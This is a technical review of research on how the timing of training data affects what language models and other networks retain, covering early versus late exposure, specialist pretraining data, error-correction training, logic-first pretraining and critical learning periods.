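Further training erodes some behaviours more than others, and one reason may be when the model first learned them. Testing this requires giving models the same material at different times, but it is hard to change only the timing. A model that starts on the material earlier often sees more of it, or sees it more times. The learning rate usually falls during a run, so an example near the beginning may move the weights ten times as far as the same example near the end. But later training has not yet overwritten material shown near the end.

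A fair test therefore keeps the number of tokens, the number of repetitions and, if possible, the learning rate the same. It also measures the models immediately and again after identical further training. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, for instance, documents about well-behaved AI changed the base model most when they came late, but more of the change survived post-training when the documents had appeared throughout.

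In Sam and colleagues' experiment, models that first saw safety material 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were often the safest under ordinary sampling. Greater exposure to the material can't explain this, because models that started earlier saw more of it. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting at 0% or 20% worked best in their main comparison, although they favour 20–60% in their overall summary. The best time to start may depend on how the model is trained afterwards.

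### The same data, before or during post-training

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, come closer to a fair test. They trained models in three stages: pretraining on web text, post-training on a smaller target dataset, and fine-tuning on something else. Most models had 135 million parameters and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens. In the main experiments, the target dataset was 30, 150 or 300 million tokens of music data, and the fine-tuning data was 200 million tokens of chemistry. They measured each model's loss on unseen music data before and after fine-tuning on chemistry.

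In the first experiment, researchers varied how much of the music data went into pretraining, from none to all of it, then post-trained every model on the full music dataset until the loss stopped improving. Right after post-training, the models were almost equally good at music. After further training on chemistry, the models with more early exposure to music had forgotten less of it. A developer who tested the models only at the end of post-training would have missed this benefit.

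In that experiment, models with early exposure also had more exposure overall, so the team ran a second one in which every model saw each music token exactly once and only the split between pretraining and post-training varied. The more music a model had seen in pretraining, the worse it was at music straight after post-training, but the better it was after the chemistry training.

Feng and colleagues say the best split lies between the two extremes. But they also report that moving more data into pretraining consistently improved the loss after fine-tuning on chemistry, which would favour putting all of it there. An intermediate split makes sense for a developer who cares about performance both before and after someone else fine-tunes the model.

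The study presents these results as graphs without exact values. *Learning to Remember* (Feng, 2026), an earlier version of the study, plots the losses of the first experiment on an axis marked from 1.4 to 2.2 and those of the second on one marked from 1.6 to 2.4. Each range covers three dataset sizes as well as the forgetting caused by chemistry, so the effect of early exposure must be well below 0.8.

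A model that learns less chemistry usually also forgets less music, so the team tried many training settings and compared the lowest music loss each approach could reach at a given chemistry loss. With the small models, early exposure improved this trade-off in all four dataset combinations tested, including two in which the target was instruction data instead of music. With 1 billion parameters, early exposure again helped for music. It made no noticeable difference with the instruction dataset Flan, but it did help with Tulu 3, which is newer and more varied.

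The second experiment matched the number of tokens and repetitions, but music made up at most about 3% of the text in pretraining and all of it in post-training. The advantage of early exposure could therefore come from dilution as well as from timing. Mixing 1% or 10% web text into the post-training data improved retention in the small models but did little by itself in the larger ones. A mixture with 10% web text is still very different from one with 97%, so the two explanations remain hard to separate.

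### Why early learning might last longer

Feng and colleagues explain their results with a two-layer linear network. The strength s of each feature is the product of two weights, a and b. Training changes a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a, so if both are zero, the feature can never grow.

Some features matter for music but never occur in web text or chemistry. A network whose pretraining includes a little music acquires these features, and post-training can then use them. Chemistry training doesn't activate them, so it leaves them intact. A network without that early exposure never acquires them and can learn music only by altering features that music shares with other text. Chemistry training then overwrites those changes.

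In this simplified network, no amount of post-training can make up for missing the music in pretraining. Real networks, however, start with small random weights instead of zeros. Suppose that a and b are equal and that the right strength for the feature is 1. In suitable units of time, the strength then grows at the rate

ds/dt = 2s(1 − s)

and takes about ½ ln(1/s₀) to reach one half, where s₀ is its starting value. A feature that starts at one millionth needs only twice as long as one that starts at one thousandth. If real networks behave like this, a late start makes learning slower without making it impossible.

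The team looked for the same pattern in OLMo 2 7B, an existing open model. They fine-tuned its instruction-trained version on 52 million tokens of chemistry and measured how much its loss rose on 50,000 examples from its instruction training. Loss rose less on examples that the base model had already predicted well. Among examples that the instruction-trained model had predicted equally well before the chemistry training, loss rose about a quarter as much on those the base model had predicted well as on those it had predicted poorly. This fits the team's explanation, but theAI's loss may also have risen less on these examples because they resemble ordinary text more closely, which chemistry training may disturb less.

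Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, also helped learning last when it was used in post-training. In the 1-billion-parameter models, it improved the trade-off between music and later learning well beyond the baseline, even without early exposure. Changes to post-training can therefore replace some of what early data provides. All of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether early exposure protects a skill equally well against RL.

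### Specialist data in pretraining

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* reports larger experiments by DatologyAI, a company that curates training data. Its researchers pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, of which up to 5% came from a specialist dataset of 300 million tokens. At 5%, the specialist dataset repeats about 33 times during pretraining. They then fine-tuned each model on the same dataset and compared it with a model trained on specialist data only during fine-tuning.

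| Specialist data | Reduction in final loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music notation | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The third column shows how much less pretraining the models with early specialist data needed to match the final loss of the others. A developer would otherwise need a lot of extra pretraining to achieve even these small reductions in loss. For proofs, the smaller model that had seen them in pretraining did better than one three times its size that had not. Scores on related tests rose too, by up to 6 percentage points in mathematics and 4 in music theory.

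The models with early exposure had seen the specialist data many more times, so this isn't a matched comparison. But the other models could be fine-tuned on the data repeatedly for as long as their loss on unseen examples kept falling. That loss began to rise after about five passes, as the models started to memorise the examples. The same data caused much less memorisation when it was diluted with general text, even after 33 passes. More repetition during fine-tuning therefore couldn't replace the early exposure. Mixing 10% general text into fine-tuning helped, but the models without early exposure still did much worse than those with it.

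With less specialist data, introducing it late could work better. The researchers took a model that had finished 180 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining and trained it on another 20 billion, 1% of them from a music dataset of only 30 million tokens. After fine-tuning, it did better than models trained on the music from the start. The number of repetitions doesn't explain this, because one of the early mixtures, with 0.1% music over 200 billion tokens, also went through the dataset between six and seven times. Diluting the specialist data with other text may therefore account for more of the benefit than introducing it early, at least for small datasets. With only 3 million tokens of music, the late mixture repeated the data about 67 times and the model still memorised too much.

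The best share of specialist data also depended on the length of pretraining. A share of 10% was best for runs shorter than about 30 billion tokens, but in longer runs repeating the specialist data began to do harm. By around 280 billion tokens, a 2% share was better than 5%.

Early exposure helped most when the rest of the pretraining text contained little related material. In a separate experiment on English-to-Japanese translation, the researchers varied how much of the ordinary pretraining text was Japanese. Adding translated sentence pairs to pretraining reduced the final loss by about 2% when a tenth of the ordinary text was Japanese, and by about 5% when only a thousandth was. By the same reasoning, early examples may add little to a disposition that ordinary web text already illustrates many times.

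Pretraining a specialized model costs far more than fine-tuning an existing one. The researchers estimate that a 1-billion-parameter model trained early on specialist data becomes cheaper overall than a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model once it has processed about 1 trillion tokens in use. For a model that few people will use, fine-tuning may be the better choice even though it works less well.

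### Teaching a model to correct its mistakes

Some skills may be impractical to add late in training. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied whether models can learn to correct an error as soon as they make it. They used computer-generated arithmetic stories, in which each step of a solution names a quantity and calculates it. The most common mistake is to name a quantity that the model can't calculate yet. For a second version of the data, they used a program to insert such mistakes, each followed by a marker meaning "go back" and then the correct step.

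The table shows average accuracy across several sets of problems, some harder than any in training. The program inserted a mistake before a step 20% of the time.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pretraining without mistakes | 91.8% |
| Pretraining with corrected mistakes | 96.2% |
| Pretraining without mistakes, then LoRA on corrected mistakes | 85.2–92.9% |
| Pretraining without mistakes, then equally long full training on corrected mistakes | 96.9% |

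When the program inserted mistakes half the time, accuracy on one of the hardest sets rose from 78% to 94%. The models rarely reproduced these mistakes, because correct steps were still more common than any particular error.

Models pretrained on data without mistakes could already recognise mistakes. After a very small change to its weights, such a model detected errors with 99% accuracy. But detecting errors did little to help the model find the right step. When the team made it go back and retry after each detected error, accuracy on a similarly hard set rose only from 78% to about 80%.

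In this experiment, the model learned error correction late in training when the team trained all its weights. It failed to learn the skill with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed, even though the team used about as many training examples as in pretraining. This shows that the skill requires larger changes to the weights than LoRA allows. Allen-Zhu (2025), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, cites the experiment as evidence that post-training comes too late to teach error correction, but the table supports only the weaker conclusion about LoRA.

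That model was trained on twice as many tokens in total as the models trained only once. It did about as well as a model trained on corrected mistakes from the beginning with the same total number of tokens, so starting with error-free data did no lasting harm. The later training amounted to a second pretraining run, and the published comparison doesn't show whether a quarter or a tenth of that would have been enough.

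Allen-Zhu also gives a new example of a skill that ordinary pretraining barely teaches. A model reads three people's birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then must give Bob's birth year without writing out its reasoning. After pretraining on 1 trillion tokens, no model with up to 8 billion parameters reliably did better than guessing among the three years, which would be right a third of the time. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

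He recommends including simple reasoning examples early in pretraining, to prepare a model for reasoning while it acquires knowledge. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiment doesn't test it, because no two runs used the same reasoning examples early in one and late in the other.

### Formal logic before ordinary text

A more extreme approach is to teach a model something before it reads any ordinary language. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, first trained a model with 254 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of logical derivations. Each example contained the premises, the steps so far and the conclusion to reach, and the model had to write the next step. For example, given "P implies Q" and "P", it should derive "Q".

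The team then discarded the parts of the network tied to logical symbols, replaced them with new ones for ordinary words, and trained the model on about 100 billion tokens of web text. On 17 tasks such as word formation and reading comprehension, its final accuracy averaged 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained only on the web text. It also reached 80% after 36 billion fewer tokens of web text. Starting with formal languages based on matching brackets gave 80.3%, and starting with procedures such as sorting gave 76.8%, so the benefit depended on the material.

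An early difference therefore remained visible after about 40 times as much other training. The difference was much smaller on general measures of language. The model's perplexity, which measures how uncertain it is about the next token, was less than 1% lower than the baseline's, and its scores on a grammar test were about the same.

The choice of tasks may exaggerate the benefit, because the team kept only tasks on which at least one of the models with symbolic training reached 80%. This excludes any task that only the baseline mastered. The main results also come from a single run of each kind. The team did not fine-tune the models afterwards, so the advantage might not persist through post-training.

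The experiment also doesn't show that logic has to come first. The baseline was never trained on the derivations, so the comparison can't separate the effect of including them from the effect of putting them first. To test whether the order matters, researchers could train a model with the same derivations placed halfway through the web text or mixed in throughout.

### Critical periods in neural networks

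The idea that a network might have a critical period predates today's language models. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) imitated a cataract by training networks to classify small, blurred images. After a certain number of epochs (passes through the data), they replaced the blurred images with sharp ones and trained for 160 more epochs, so every network had the same amount of training on sharp images.

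If the blur lasted longer than the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network's final error was up to three times as high as normal. The team also blurred the images for 40 epochs at a time, starting at different points in training. The damage was greatest when the blur began around epoch 30 and almost disappeared when it began much later. The pattern resembled results from kittens with one eye covered. The pattern also appeared when the learning rate stayed constant, so the falling learning rate was not the only cause.

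The kind of early data mattered as much as its timing. Turning the images upside down or shuffling their labels did no lasting damage. Blurring the images did more damage than replacing them with random noise, even though noise contains no information about them. The network learned from blurred images to ignore fine detail and had trouble unlearning this, so starting with misleading data was worse than starting late.

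Achille and colleagues traced the effect to Fisher information, which measures how much a network's output changes when its weights change slightly. Fisher information rose quickly early in training and then fell, and the network was most vulnerable to blur when Fisher information was high. They concluded that a network forms its strongest connections early and then becomes less able to reorganise them. This explanation may not apply to language models, because Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining made them more sensitive to changes in their weights.

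Later work extended the result. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), a network received two inputs, one of which was blurred at first. The network permanently relied less on that input, but its accuracy suffered less because it could use the other. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports similar effects in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically, and attributes them to the networks' depth and the structure of their data.

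People who start a second language later usually learn it less well, but Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, found no clear sign of this in models trained on recorded speech. Those that started the second language later tended to distinguish its sounds better. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which learning a first language beforehand improved a text model's second language. Language models transfer knowledge well and forget easily, and both tendencies favour whatever they learn last.

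Under the economists' strict definition, a period is critical only if the same teaching would have no effect at any other time. None of the experiments with language models shows this. Even the networks that began with blurred images learned a good deal from sharp ones later, although they hadn't caught up by the end of training. The experiment with 40 epochs of blur is good evidence of a sensitive period, because it kept the blur the same and varied only its timing.

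For language models, the most sensitive period depends on when researchers measure the result. In the matched experiment by Feng and colleagues, an extra token of music data helped more in post-training if the model was tested immediately, but more in pretraining if it was tested after training on chemistry. Correcting errors late seems harder but still possible, since late training succeeded once it could change all the weights and continue for long enough. Most of these experiments concern skills or knowledge. The closest evidence on dispositions, from Sam and colleagues, gives no reason to think that the start of pretraining is the only chance to make a model safe.
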